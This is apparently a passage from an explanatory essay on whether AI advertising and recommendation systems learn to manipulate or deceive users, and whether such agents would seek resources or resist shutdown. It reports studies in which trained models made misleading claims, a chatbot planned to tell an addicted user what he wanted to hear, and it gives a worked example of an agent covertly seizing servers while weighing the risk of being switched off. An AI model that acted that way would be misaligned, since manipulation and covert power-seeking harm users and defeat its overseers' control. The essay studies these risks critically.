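El and Zou had a model write two messages about each product, candidate or article, and twenty simulated people chose the one they preferred. They trained the model on whichever message won the most votes. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what each member of the audience had thought of the two messages. Another language model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for misleading claims. In the elections and social media tasks, it counted any figure that didn't appear in the source as misleading.

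The table gives the results for the second method. A model no better than its untrained self would win 50 per cent of the time.

| Task | Model | Wins against untrained version | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
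| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's summary lists a 6.3 per cent gain in sales beside a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 points raised deception by 5.7 per cent, and the method that raised deception by 14 per cent raised sales by 5.9 points. The 14 per cent is also a relative increase, from about 23 misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 27. GPT-4o checked the untrained model's pitches three times and flagged anywhere from 18 to 26 of them, so a difference of four could easily come from inconsistent checking.

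The change in Qwen's social media posts is much clearer. About 17 of 1,024 posts contained invented figures before training and about 49 did afterwards, and repeated checks gave almost the same counts.

Success and misleading claims didn't always increase together, however. Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate, while Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but hardly sold any better. Most of the flagged claims were probably minor, too. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, when the article had reported at least 78.

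El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by demographic details, such as age and income, instead of short biographies. The models again learned to win. Misleading sales pitches rose by 18 per cent on average, and populist language in campaign statements by 19 per cent. But invented figures in the election task did not change on average, and the models encouraged unsafe behaviour slightly less often than before. How training affects honesty therefore seems to depend partly on the audience.

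### Did the researchers write users who were easy to manipulate?

These experiments may have found manipulation because the researchers put people who reward it into the simulations. That is a serious objection to any claim about how often real systems manipulate people, or how much harm they do. It is a weaker objection to the claim that a system can learn to manipulate, because in most cases the software learned how to exploit the weakness the researchers had supplied.

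The objection applies most strongly to the recommender that polarised its readers, because its strategy depends entirely on the rule that opposing posts make people more partisan. The experiments on real users of X and Facebook gave little support to the idea that feeds make people extreme, so this simulation shouldn't count as evidence that they do. It does show that ordinary reinforcement learning can find a way to change people when one exists, even if the first steps lose clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the rule about opposing posts, but the recommender learned on its own to work in three phases and to leave centrists alone.

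Krueger and colleagues' news service has the same weakness, and they stress that they programmed its readers to change. But their game has no simulated people, so the objection doesn't affect their finding that selection can reward long-term strategies in short-sighted programs.

Williams and colleagues accept that parts of their settings are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. Their main defence is that a small minority of users whose feedback can be gamed is enough for a model to learn to manipulate. It is easy to believe that 2 per cent of people would approve of bad advice they wanted to hear. The booking setting doesn't need gullible users, because anyone might thank a chatbot for a booking if they couldn't see that it had failed.

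The researchers also tested whether the chatbot could target gameable users without being told they were gullible. In one test, the only difference between the two groups was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red faster than it had learned to target those described as gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made it more careful at first. In another test, both groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with the rest. A system that cannot reliably identify gameable users may therefore also harm people who would never reward it for doing so.

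Half of the users in these extra tests were gameable, so the tests don't show that the chatbot could pick out gameable users from such limited clues if they made up only 2 per cent of the total.

El and Zou's audience is less open to the objection, because nobody told its members to like false claims. Each simulated person had a character to play and a choice to make. Some of the characters were odd customers for electronics, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, but the researchers also tested the pitches on 38 real people. They preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent, almost the same as the 55.9 per cent in the simulation. (Each person made about two dozen choices, so this is weaker evidence than 925 separate people would provide.)

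The simulated shoppers therefore seem to have been a fair guide to which pitches real people like. But the test doesn't show that real people reward deception. Only about one in forty of the trained model's pitches was misleading, so the 49 pairs in the test probably included one or two at most. Real customers can also look a product up or return it, which El and Zou acknowledge might discourage false claims.

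Williams and colleagues also cite evidence from outside the simulations. In a study by Wen and others (2024), language models trained on human approval learned to convince real evaluators that wrong answers were right. Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. That fits their results, but a few cases can't show that the training was responsible.

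### Did any of these systems plan to manipulate people?

Carroll and colleagues tie intent to reasoning or planning. They also discuss a more detailed definition by their co-author Henry Ashton, under which a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

Each program in Krueger and colleagues' game was optimised only for the current round, so none planned to cooperate for the sake of later rounds. The selection procedure copied whichever programs had scored well. El and Zou's models could have come to make misleading claims in a similar way. If a pitch that mentions silicone happens to win more votes, training makes similar pitches more likely, whether or not the model considers deceiving anyone.

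The polarising recommender is a harder case. On Ashton's definition, it might have intended to get clicks but not to polarise the reader. It gave up clicks early in the session to get more later, and did so only with readers on whom this worked, which looks like planning. But it had no separate model of a reader's opinions and could not observe them. It had learned that showing right-wing posts at a certain point tended to lead to more clicks by the end of the session, without predicting that the reader would become more partisan.

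Williams and colleagues asked a trained chatbot to write private notes before each reply. In the conversation with the restaurant owner, it wrote that it needed to "validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy". The notes also included a plan to avoid mentioning the negative consequences of his addiction. They are the most direct evidence of planning in any of the four studies.

These notes are still hard to interpret. The chatbot had not written any during training, and the researchers repeatedly pressed it in their instructions to explain its deepest motives. A language model's written reasoning also may not match the process that produces its answer. The chatbot may have learned to encourage people because encouragement earned approval, and come up with reasons only when the researchers asked for them. In the notes, it nearly always argued that the harmful advice would be good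 for the user, sometimes by misreading the facts of the case, so anyone searching them for malicious plans would mostly have found concern for the user's welfare.

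## Do the advertising systems now in use have this incentive?

On a large platform such as Facebook, several programs share the work that the thought experiment gives to one system. One predicts how people will respond to each advertisement, another orders the posts in the feed, and an auction chooses the winning advertisement and sets its price. Teams of people decide what each program should maximise and test whether changes are profitable. Any of these programs or teams, or the company as a whole, could have an incentive to change users.

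### What the auction and the feed reward

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says in its guidance for advertisers that it scores each advertisement in an auction by multiplying the bid by the predicted chance of a response, as in the earlier auction, and adding an amount for quality. That amount falls if people keep hiding the advertisement. In the earlier auction, the mobile game beat the shoe shop by 2.5 cents to 2. If Meta's software took a cent off the game's score because people kept hiding its advertisement, the shoe shop would win.

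The prediction covers only a short period. A click comes within seconds, and Meta's usual setting for purchases counts those made within seven days of a click. That is slightly longer than the six days the habit-forming posts took to break even, but the software counts only whether this woman buys these shoes this week, not whether the advertisement also makes her spend more evenings on Instagram next month.

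Meta judges improvements to this software the same way. PPC Land reports that in the third quarter of 2025 a new ranking model raised conversions on Instagram by more than 2 per cent in tests. Lattice, a shared design that has let Meta retire about a hundred smaller models, raised conversions by nearly 3 per cent for advertisements promoting apps.

The feed matters more, because it determines how many slots there are to sell. Its software typically predicts how likely someone is to watch, like, share or comment on each post, and combines the predictions using weights that people have chosen. Most of these predictions also concern the next few minutes, but the company tracks the totals over much longer periods. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told investors that better recommendations had led people to spend 5 per cent more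 time on Facebook.

Engineers achieve such gains largely by experiment. They give a new version of the ranking to a small share of users for a few weeks, compare revenue and how many people keep coming back, and adopt the version if it does well. Krueger and colleagues studied this kind of selection, which could favour a feed that happened to build habits.

### Where platforms have used reinforcement learning

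Some platforms have designed the software itself to take account of effects over a longer period. In 2019, Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google described a YouTube recommender that used reinforcement learning to choose from millions of videos. Its reward covered what a viewer did over the following four to ten hours, so recommending a video could be rewarded for what the viewer watched afterwards. The New York Times reported that Chen had called it YouTube's most successful launch in two years, with a rise of nearly 1 per cent in views across the site.

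Chen also said that the system could lead users towards a different state, instead of recommending what was already familiar. She may have meant something as harmless as getting a viewer interested in pottery, but she helped build the system, and her description is close to the fourth step of the advertising story. However, a horizon of four to ten hours covers only an evening's viewing. A system with that horizon has no incentive to give up five days of impressions to create a habit, although it might create one by accident.

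Facebook used reinforcement learning for a smaller decision, whether to send someone a notification. Its older software predicted whether the person would tap on the notification. In 2018, Facebook's engineers reported that for some notifications they had switched to a form of Q-learning, the method that Kasirzadeh and Evans later used in their simulation. The reward was a measure of the person's later activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification sent.

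The new software compared the expected result of sending a notification with that of not sending it. It was therefore estimating how much a notification would change someone's behaviour, which an ordinary click predictor doesn't do. Facebook reported that activity increased. The longer horizon may also have spared some people pointless notifications, because even a notification that someone taps on achieves nothing if she was about to open the app anyway.

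### An ad writer trained on clicks

Meta has since used reinforcement learning on the advertisements themselves. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a language model that rewrites advertisers' text. If a bookshop types an invitation to come in at the weekend, the model suggests variations, and the shop can choose up to five versions to run.

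The researchers started with records of advertisers who had tried several texts with the same picture and the same audience. In each pair of texts, they marked the one with the higher click-through rate as better. They used these pairs to train a *reward model*, which scores a text by how well it is likely to do, and then trained AdLlama to write texts that maximised this quantity:

Reward model's score − *β* × (difference from the starting model) − *α* × (length)

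The numbers *β* and *α* set the weights of the two penalties. The first penalty keeps AdLlama from drifting too far from the way it wrote before this training. The researchers added the second because the model tended to write advertisements that were too long. This looks like a mild case of Goodhart's law, in which the reward model gave longer texts higher scores and training then pushed length too far.

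From February to April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a similar model that had only learned to imitate good examples. AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7 per cent, from about 3.1 to 3.3 per cent of impressions, though the true gain could plausibly be from under 1 per cent to 13 per cent. Advertisers with AdLlama also created more ad variations, 19.9 on average compared with 16.8, which suggests that they liked what it wrote.

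El and Zou had to invent an audience for their sales pitches, but AdLlama learned from the clicks of real people. It still has little scope to manipulate anyone, because it has no information about who will read the text, its reward depends on nothing after the click, and the advertiser has to approve every version. But these limits wouldn't prevent it from learning that exaggeration attracts clicks. Jiang and colleagues discuss creativity, tone and the variety of advertisements on the platform in the limitations of their work, but not accuracy.

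The AdLlama paper also acknowledges that clicks are a proxy for purchases. AdLlama learned from a single batch of past results, and the paper proposes training it on the results of its own advertisements as well, so that it can try new kinds of text. It suggests the method would also suit customer-support agents, which talk to people over several turns. A model trained that way would have more opportunity to influence each person than one that writes a few lines for everybody.

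### Advertisements in ChatGPT

ChatGPT now shows advertisements next to conversations, and conversation was the more persuasive medium in the experiments on books and politics. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out the company's principles in January, before ChatGPT showed any advertisements. OpenAI says that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and that they are labelled and kept separate from the answers. It also says that it keeps conversations private from advertisers, lets users turn off personalisation, does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and puts users' trust ahead of revenue.

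EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the advertising software worked by October:

1. It turns the conversation into search queries and numerical summaries, and uses them to look for possible advertisements.
2. A language model interprets the conversation and nominates candidates.
3. Filters check the candidates for relevance, likely engagement, policy and the advertiser's budget.
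4. An auction decides which advertisement appears and at what price.
5. A different model writes a neutral introduction, and the advertisement appears below ChatGPT's reply.

ChatGPT's ad auction resembles those elsewhere. OpenAI's help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, describes a second-price auction weighted by relevance, in which advertisers can pay for views or clicks, and recommends a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), the advertising business was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August, and most campaigns used bids priced by the click or optimised for an outcome such as a purchase. So ChatGPT's advertising system isn't mainly maximising impressions either.

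The programs that choose the advertisements are separate from the model that writes the answers. If OpenAI also keeps advertising revenue out of that model's training, the model can't raise its score by steering people towards a sponsor's product. Keeping revenue out of training matters more than separating the programs, because a model rewarded in training for advertising revenue would have an incentive to increase it even if another program chose the advertisements.

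### Will the separation last?

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who resigned from OpenAI as the advertising tests began, argued in the New York Times that the first version of the ads would probably follow the company's principles. She worried about later versions, because OpenAI was building a business that would give it strong reasons to override its own rules. There is some precedent for a change of mind, since OpenAI had once treated advertising as a "last resort", then cited the cost of running AI systems when it announced the plan (Storyboard18, 2026).

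OpenAI could earn much more from advertising. A rate of $1 billion a year is less than a dollar for each of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users, though some of them see no advertisements. Meta earned nearly $50 in advertising revenue per daily user in 2024, although weekly and daily users aren't strictly comparable. Moving advertisements closer to the answers might be one way for OpenAI to increase its revenue.

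OpenAI has already moved in this direction without breaking its stated rules. Its *Reimagining advertising with AI*, from September 2026, announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let people who click on an advertisement talk to an agent that a business has sponsored. The user chooses to click, so this is much less covert than the unlabelled chatbot that sold books. But in that experiment, the chatbot was nearly as persuasive even with labels and a warning. A promise that advertising won't influence ChatGPT's answers also gives users little protection here, because the whole conversation is an advertisement.

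Users and advertisers would also find it hard to check whether OpenAI keeps its promise. NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model* argues that users can't see the training data or methods, so they can't tell whether OpenAI has subtly tilted the answers towards one product. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*, explains that OpenAI's system writes the queries it matches to advertisements, and that advertisers can't see them.

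OpenAI replies that trust is good for business and that its users haven't lost trust in it. In a March update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it reported no effect on its measures of consumer trust and said that people seldom dismissed the advertisements. In August it said that its measures remained strong. It had also said in its January announcement (Fortune, 2026) that it already had strong subscription and business sales, so it doesn't depend on advertising alone.

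These measures would probably catch clumsy advertising, but they are less useful against influence that most people don't notice, such as the unlabelled bookseller's. A better test would be to ask the same shopping questions from many accounts, some with advertisements and some without, and check whether the accounts with advertisements get answers that favour companies that advertise. This would miss a bias that affected both groups equally, so testers would also need to compare answers from before and after a company began to advertise.

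OpenAI has had ad space in ChatGPT that it couldn't fill, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. This suggests that the pressure to keep people talking is still weak, because an extra hour of conversation earns little if it only produces more empty slots. The deals with Magnite and PubMatic let advertisers buy those slots through outside software. If the deals succeed, each extra hour will earn more, and OpenAI will give up more revenue by keeping its promise not to optimise for time spent.

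### Does a personal agent feed the advertising system?

Meta's Muse, a personal agent launched in September 2026, comes closer than any of these systems to gathering what the advertising maximiser learns in the second and third steps. It can read its user's email, make purchases and work while the app is closed. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) analysed the agent's internal instructions and found that every hour it updates files on the user and the people she mentions, and that it tries to infer goals she has never stated. It also records which prompts work on her. One example in the instructions describes a user who responds better to short nudges after ten at night.

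Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that Muse, its personal AI agent, does not share conversations, or the data stored on its dedicated virtual computer, with the company's advertising systems. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* reports that, according to Meta, the product contains no advertising. Muse is free for most uses, with paid plans for people who want more, so advertisements do not fund it directly, though they do fund Meta.

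Meta's promise doesn't address data that reaches its advertising system indirectly. Suppose Muse books a hotel for someone, and the hotel's website reports bookings to Meta to measure the hotel's advertising, as many websites do. Meta's advertising system might then receive data about the trip without receiving anything from Muse's files.

TIME found that Muse agents do send lessons out of the virtual computer, with names removed, including lessons about when nudges are most persuasive. Meta confirmed that it uses such lessons to improve the product. Collecting them is a way to learn what influences people in general, and it would remain useful even if nobody ever looked at one woman's dossier.

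Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used conversations with a different assistant, the Meta AI chatbot in Facebook and Instagram, to help determine which advertisements and posts people see (Roytburg, 2025). An expert in that article expected the next step to be chatbots designed to keep people talking. Keeping Muse separate from advertising is therefore a choice Meta has made for one product and could change.

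Meta will have to earn money from Muse. Bell (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*, reports that Zuckerberg expects the agent to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps. Subscriptions or fees on purchases might achieve that without advertising. But fees would create their own incentive, because an agent that earned a share of each sale would earn more if its user bought more.

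### The company as the optimiser

A company can pursue revenue for years, notice what works and change its software accordingly. It can therefore behave like the goal-directed system in the story even if each of its programs optimises only for the next few minutes. Two cases at Meta show how this can happen.

In January 2018, Facebook announced that it would rank posts to encourage "meaningful social interactions". It was not simply trying to increase time on the site, since Zuckerberg told investors that recent changes, such as showing fewer viral videos, had already cut that time by about 50 million hours a day. But according to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal reported on in 2021, Facebook also made the change because people had been commenting and posting less, and staff feared that they might eventually stop using the site.

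The new ranking gave points for different responses. According to the Journal, a like was worth 1 point, a simple reshare 5 and a substantial comment 30. On this scale, a post with 100 likes and 2 long comments scores 160 points, while one with 20 likes and 10 long comments from people having an argument scores 320. (The real scores included other adjustments, such as how close two people were.)

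The Journal reported that publishers and political parties responded by posting angrier material, because it now reached more people. One Polish party's staff estimated that the negative share of their posts had risen from half to 80 per cent. Facebook's researchers warned about the effects and proposed changes. The company adopted some of them for posts about politics and health but, according to the documents, Zuckerberg resisted extending one of them if it would substantially reduce interactions.

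Facebook replied that the ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades beforehand. That is fair, and the experiments on feeds give little reason to think that ranking alone makes people extreme. The documents are better evidence of how the company made its choices than of how ranking affected users. Staff told the company that the proxy was rewarding something they didn't want, but it still treated the effect on the proxy as a reason against fixing the problem.

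The second case concerns advertisements for scams. In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta blocked an advertiser only if its software estimated the probability of fraud at 95 per cent or more. If the estimate was lower but still high enough to raise suspicion, Meta charged the advertiser more. An advertiser with an estimate of 90 per cent could therefore keep advertising at a higher price.

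Reuters also found that in the first half of 2025, Meta let its staff give up no more than 0.15 per cent of the company's revenue, or about $135 million, by acting against suspicious advertisers. People who clicked on scam advertisements were likely to see more of them, because the software that personalises advertisements treated the click as a sign of interest.

This last detail resembles the case of the chatbot that learned to give harmful advice to the few users who would reward it. A click predictor can learn that certain people click on offers of miracle investments even if it can't identify scams. The auction then shows those people more of these offers, so the software directs the fraudsters' lies to the people most likely to believe them.

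Meta said that the documents gave a selective view. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10 per cent estimate rough and too broad because it included many legitimate advertisements, but he did not give a corrected figure. He said that higher prices for suspected fraudsters were meant to discourage them, and that tests had shown fewer reports of scams and slightly lower revenue. According to Meta, users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 per cent in eighteen months. This fall suggests that Meta does act against scams, but given the revenue limit, it also seems to have decided how much revenue it would give up to do so.

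### What juries decided about addictive design

American courts have also treated the company, not the software, as responsible for keeping people online. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young user, a day after a New Mexico jury ruled against Meta (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The Los Angeles case concerned designs that had kept her hooked, and the jury awarded $6 million (KFBK News Radio, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026). In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Both companies appealed in July.

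It was already well known before the verdict that companies had set goals for how much time people spend on their products. YouTube, for example, set a target in 2012 of a billion hours of viewing a day, and reached it in 2016. The jury went further by holding two companies liable for the harm their designs had done to one person. But a design can be addictive because staff chose features such as endless scrolling, because ranking software learned what would keep people watching, or both, so the verdict doesn't establish that any program had learned to create an addiction.

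Some critics of social media also have doubts about the verdicts. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) urges supporters to think about what they are cheering for, but it also accuses Meta of putting growth metrics ahead of users' safety for years. So the argument is partly about what the law should do, not only about what Meta was trying to increase.

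### Which conditions hold today?

The systems in use meet the three conditions for an incentive to change people to very different degrees.

| System | Counts later behaviour? | Can change people? | Would gain from a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad auctions | For up to about a week, and only for the advertiser's own sale | Slightly | Slightly |
| Feeds | For minutes or hours in the known cases | Yes | Yes, within that time |
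| AdLlama | Only the click | Slightly | If the wording itself wins the click |
| ChatGPT's answers | Not advertising revenue, according to OpenAI | Yes | Not through advertising, if so |
| Muse | Not advertising revenue, according to Meta | Yes | Not through advertising, if so |
| The company | For years | Yes, through all its products | Yes |

Only the company clearly meets all three conditions over a period long enough to build habits. The advertising story's first claim, that the objective rewards manipulation, is therefore plausible for a business that sells people's attention, though the rewards for keeping users happy discourage manipulation. The second claim, that a system learns to manipulate, has much weaker support outside the laboratory. Nobody has shown publicly that an advertising system in use has learned, as the polarising recommender did, to give up clicks now in order to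 change someone and get more clicks later. The scam advertisements show that ordinary software can learn to exploit weaknesses people already have, but this doesn't require planning ahead.

A company could combine the conditions in one system by training a sponsored agent on its sales to each customer over a year. The agent could hold a conversation with a customer, remember what had worked on her before, and be rewarded for anything that made her a better customer next month. Each of these features already exists in some product or experiment, and OpenAI is already testing agents that businesses sponsor. The year-long reward is still missing, and it is harder to train on than clicks.

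## Would the system go on to seek money, computing power and control?

An agent that had learned over a year to manipulate its customers might still never try to acquire anything beyond their purchases. The last step of the advertising story, in which the system gains money, computing power or access, therefore needs its own argument. The usual one adapts Omohundro's chess robot:

1. The system chooses whatever it expects to bring in the most impressions.
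2. Money buys ad slots, computing power improves predictions, and a system shows no advertisements once somebody has switched it off.
3. Some of the system's possible actions would get it more money or computing power, or make it harder to switch off.
4. It will therefore take those actions, unless they cost more impressions than they bring in.

The exception matters because resources are rarely free. Suppose the system has $6,000 and can spend it on impressions or on a server. At the earlier price of $2,000 per million, the money buys 3 million impressions straight away. The server improves the system's predictions enough to bring in 50,000 extra impressions a day, so it takes 60 days to catch up. A system that counts only the current week would therefore buy the impressions, while one that counts a whole year would buy the server and get about 18 million. Whether gathering resources is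 worthwhile depends on the system's horizon, as it did for building a habit in the woman with the video app.

Bostrom gave the general version of this argument in 2012 as the *instrumental convergence* thesis. He argued that some intermediate aims would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this conflates the claim that many agents would find such aims useful with the claim that they would pursue them. Money would help with many of his own goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A third, much stronger claim is that many agents would seek so much power that humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

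The advertising scenario requires the system to seek resources, but not to take over the world. For example, the system could lie to a finance director to get a bigger server budget and never seek anything more.

### What the theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to replace the informal argument with mathematics. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent in a universe of separate regions. The agent gives each region a value based on its final state, adds up the values, and follows the plan with the highest total. It can spend resources in a region, extract them, or leave the region alone.

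Suppose the advertising system cares only about impressions on its own app, and the company's payroll department has some servers. Without those servers, the system can get at most 10 million impressions. If it takes them over, it can recover the resources it spent on the takeover and reach 12 million. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that in a case like this, every optimal plan takes resources from the part of the world the agent doesn't care about. They also proved that this can hold even if the agent cares a little about that part. If the worst possible damage to the payroll mattered to the system only as much as losing a million impressions, it would still take the servers, because it would gain 2 million. If the damage mattered more than that gain, the theorem would no longer apply, and the system might leave the servers alone.

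The same reasoning applies to trade. The system would rent the servers from the payroll department if renting brought in more than seizing them, and would stop renting if that changed.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model has limits. Their agent always finds the best plan, which no real program can do, so the theorems may reveal little about what a limited program would discover. The agent is also outside the universe it acts on, which makes it hard to represent an agent protecting itself or improving its own thinking, two of the three things the advertising argument is about.

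Alexander Turner and his colleagues dealt more directly with being switched off in theorems from 2021, which Thorstad sets out in detail. They assumed that nobody knows what the agent wants. Suppose the agent can either let people switch it off or stay on and choose one of three other outcomes. There are 24 ways to rank the four outcomes, and being switched off comes top in 6 of them. Staying on is better in the other 18, or 75 per cent. If staying on gave the agent 99 outcomes to choose from, the figure would be 99 per cent. They proved much more generally that, for most ways of assigning rewards, an agent does best by keeping its options open.

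They also conjectured that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad points out that the theorems don't establish this, and that counting rankings is a poor guide to behaviour anyway. He imagines replacing the "off" outcome with Dreamland, a large set of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, which the agent can move between but never leave. With 300 kinds of sheep-counting and three other outcomes, one of the 300 would come top in 99 per cent of rankings. If the counting argument works, engineers can easily get agents to enter Dreamland. If it fails for Dreamland because an agent would see all those states as much the same, it is hard to see why it should show that agents would avoid being switched off.

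Thorstad also doubts that an agent could easily have had the same numbers attached to different actions. He gives helping an old lady across the road a value of 1 and robbing her a value of −100. Someone could have those two values swapped, but he didn't avoid that by luck. His upbringing didn't assign values at random, and neither does AI training.

These objections weaken the advertising argument less than the general thesis, because the thought experiment specifies the system's goal. Being switched off means no more impressions, so a system that maximises impressions would prefer to stay on, and we can conclude this without counting rankings. The argument is still open to doubt because training might not produce a system whose only goal is impressions.

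Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to identify what is true in the thesis. He treats power as the range of results an agent can bring about, including gambles between results. If one position lets an agent do everything another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the first. Staying switched on roughly meets this condition, because an agent that is on can always do nothing. Free information also meets it, because an agent can ignore it. Money and computing power are less certain to meet it, since they would have to help with every possible goal.

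In most real choices, gaining one kind of power means giving up another. Suppose an agent facing four possible outcomes can have either a veto or a boost. The veto rules out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The boost raises any one outcome to a 50 per cent chance and leaves the other three sharing the rest equally. An agent that hates one outcome and is content with the others should take the veto, which gives it a 100 per cent chance of being content, compared with 83 per cent for the boost. An agent that wants only one outcome should take the boost, which gives it a 50 per cent chance, compared with 33 per cent for the veto. Nobody can predict the agent's choice without knowing how picky it is, and Tarsney proves that no general ranking of power solves this problem.

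He thinks the thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, which would serve almost any goal. It may predict little about agents surrounded by powerful rivals, for whom seeking power is risky. An advertising system today is in the second situation, because it faces competitors, regulators and its own company's security staff.

### Which advertising systems could seek power?

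The theorems describe ideal agents, and most advertising software is nothing like one. Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, sets out three groups of conditions that a system must meet before it would seek power in ways its makers didn't intend:

- **Agency.** The system makes plans, its plans control its behaviour, it sticks to them, and the plans it considers include ones for gaining power.
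- **Motivation.** It cares about results in the world, far enough ahead to gain the power and then use it.
- **Incentive.** Given everything it cares about, seeking power looks better than the best alternative.

A click predictor wouldn't seek money, computing power or control, because it isn't goal-directed. More computing power might make its predictions more accurate, but the predictor doesn't make plans, so it can't plan to acquire a server.

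It is harder to say whether a recommender with a long horizon would seek power. The one that polarised simulated readers behaved somewhat as if it were planning, but it could only choose posts and learn about clicks. A real recommender might in principle show the company's own engineers posts that made them keener to buy it servers. But to learn this in training, it would have to connect the outcomes of a handful of budget meetings with posts that a few people out of millions had seen months earlier. Such a recommender could learn to manipulate its users without coming close to seeking power.

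Suppose a company gives a general agent, built on a language model, a budget, an email account and the instruction to grow advertising revenue over five years. The agent has to plan, and its training text includes enough about business, crime and artificial intelligence to show how power helps. Carlsmith thinks existing agents meet many of the conditions for agency and motivation. He expects later ones to meet them by default, because companies want agents that can carry out long projects. He gives growing a company over five years as an example of a task that probably needs a fairly long time horizon.

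Whether this agent seeks power depends on its incentives. Carlsmith asks how satisfied the agent is with its best legitimate option, how much it wants the extra power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, how bad failure would be, and how likely success is. In an invented example, honest work brings in $10 million a year. The agent could also secretly take over another department's servers, which would raise revenue to $14 million if nobody noticed. If somebody did, the company would shut the agent down and it would earn nothing.

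| The agent's situation | Chance of success needed to make the takeover worthwhile |
|---|---|
| It cares only about revenue | More than 71% |
| It also dislikes taking the servers, as much as losing $2 million, whether or not anybody notices | More than 86% |
| It has the same dislike, and the company has given it enough servers to earn $12 million honestly | It is never worthwhile |

An agent can therefore have a reason to seek power and still have better reasons not to. The table applies to an agent that weighs its options sensibly and knows its chances. An overconfident agent might try the takeover when it shouldn't.

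Carlsmith thinks much of the classic writing on AI risk skipped this calculation by imagining an AI so far ahead of everyone else that it could take over easily and in many different ways. Such an AI needn't worry about failure, and if it objects to one method it can use another, so even a small benefit would be enough reason to take over. He finds it disturbingly plausible that very rapid progress could produce such an AI, but not certain, because other capable AIs would already exist and could help to restrain it.

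### Working towards a goal without seizing everything

The general agent might also be less single-minded than the table assumes. Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that a system can reliably push towards an outcome without taking every opportunity to bring it about. An ordinary thermostat, for example, pushes a room towards 68 degrees Fahrenheit. A cleverer one might also open the windows. The most extreme version would pay for research, influence its owner's culture and build a mining empire to keep the room at that temperature.

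Grace thinks useful systems could stop well short of that. They might plan strategically to keep Walmart profitable but never consider manipulating everybody's brains, because their designers trained them to behave like someone running a business. An advertising agent of this kind would negotiate for ad slots and plan for Christmas, as a good media buyer does, but would not look for strange new ways to get more impressions. Companies would have reason to prefer it, since employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

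Benson-Tilsen and Soares offer a partial reply. A powerful system that only approximates a perfect maximiser would still probably take the resources if it could work out how, so limits that come from a lack of ability may disappear as ability grows. But this reply assumes that the system approximates a maximiser. It might instead be like a media buyer who becomes much cleverer and just gets better at buying ads.

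Grace herself expects the market to favour somewhat more goal-directed systems than would be best for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyer. Advertising is a clear example, since an agent that raises revenue by keeping people awake benefits the company that bought it but leaves those people tired.

Grace also argues that short-term goals give a system little reason to gather resources. Someone who cares most about winning a timed game of chess shouldn't spend the game raising money to invest in better chess. An agent running a 30-day campaign would likewise have no reason to buy the $6,000 server, which takes 60 days to pay off. It might still rent one by the hour if the extra impressions arrived the same day. A short horizon therefore limits how much a system would invest in resources, but doesn't remove every reason to acquire them.

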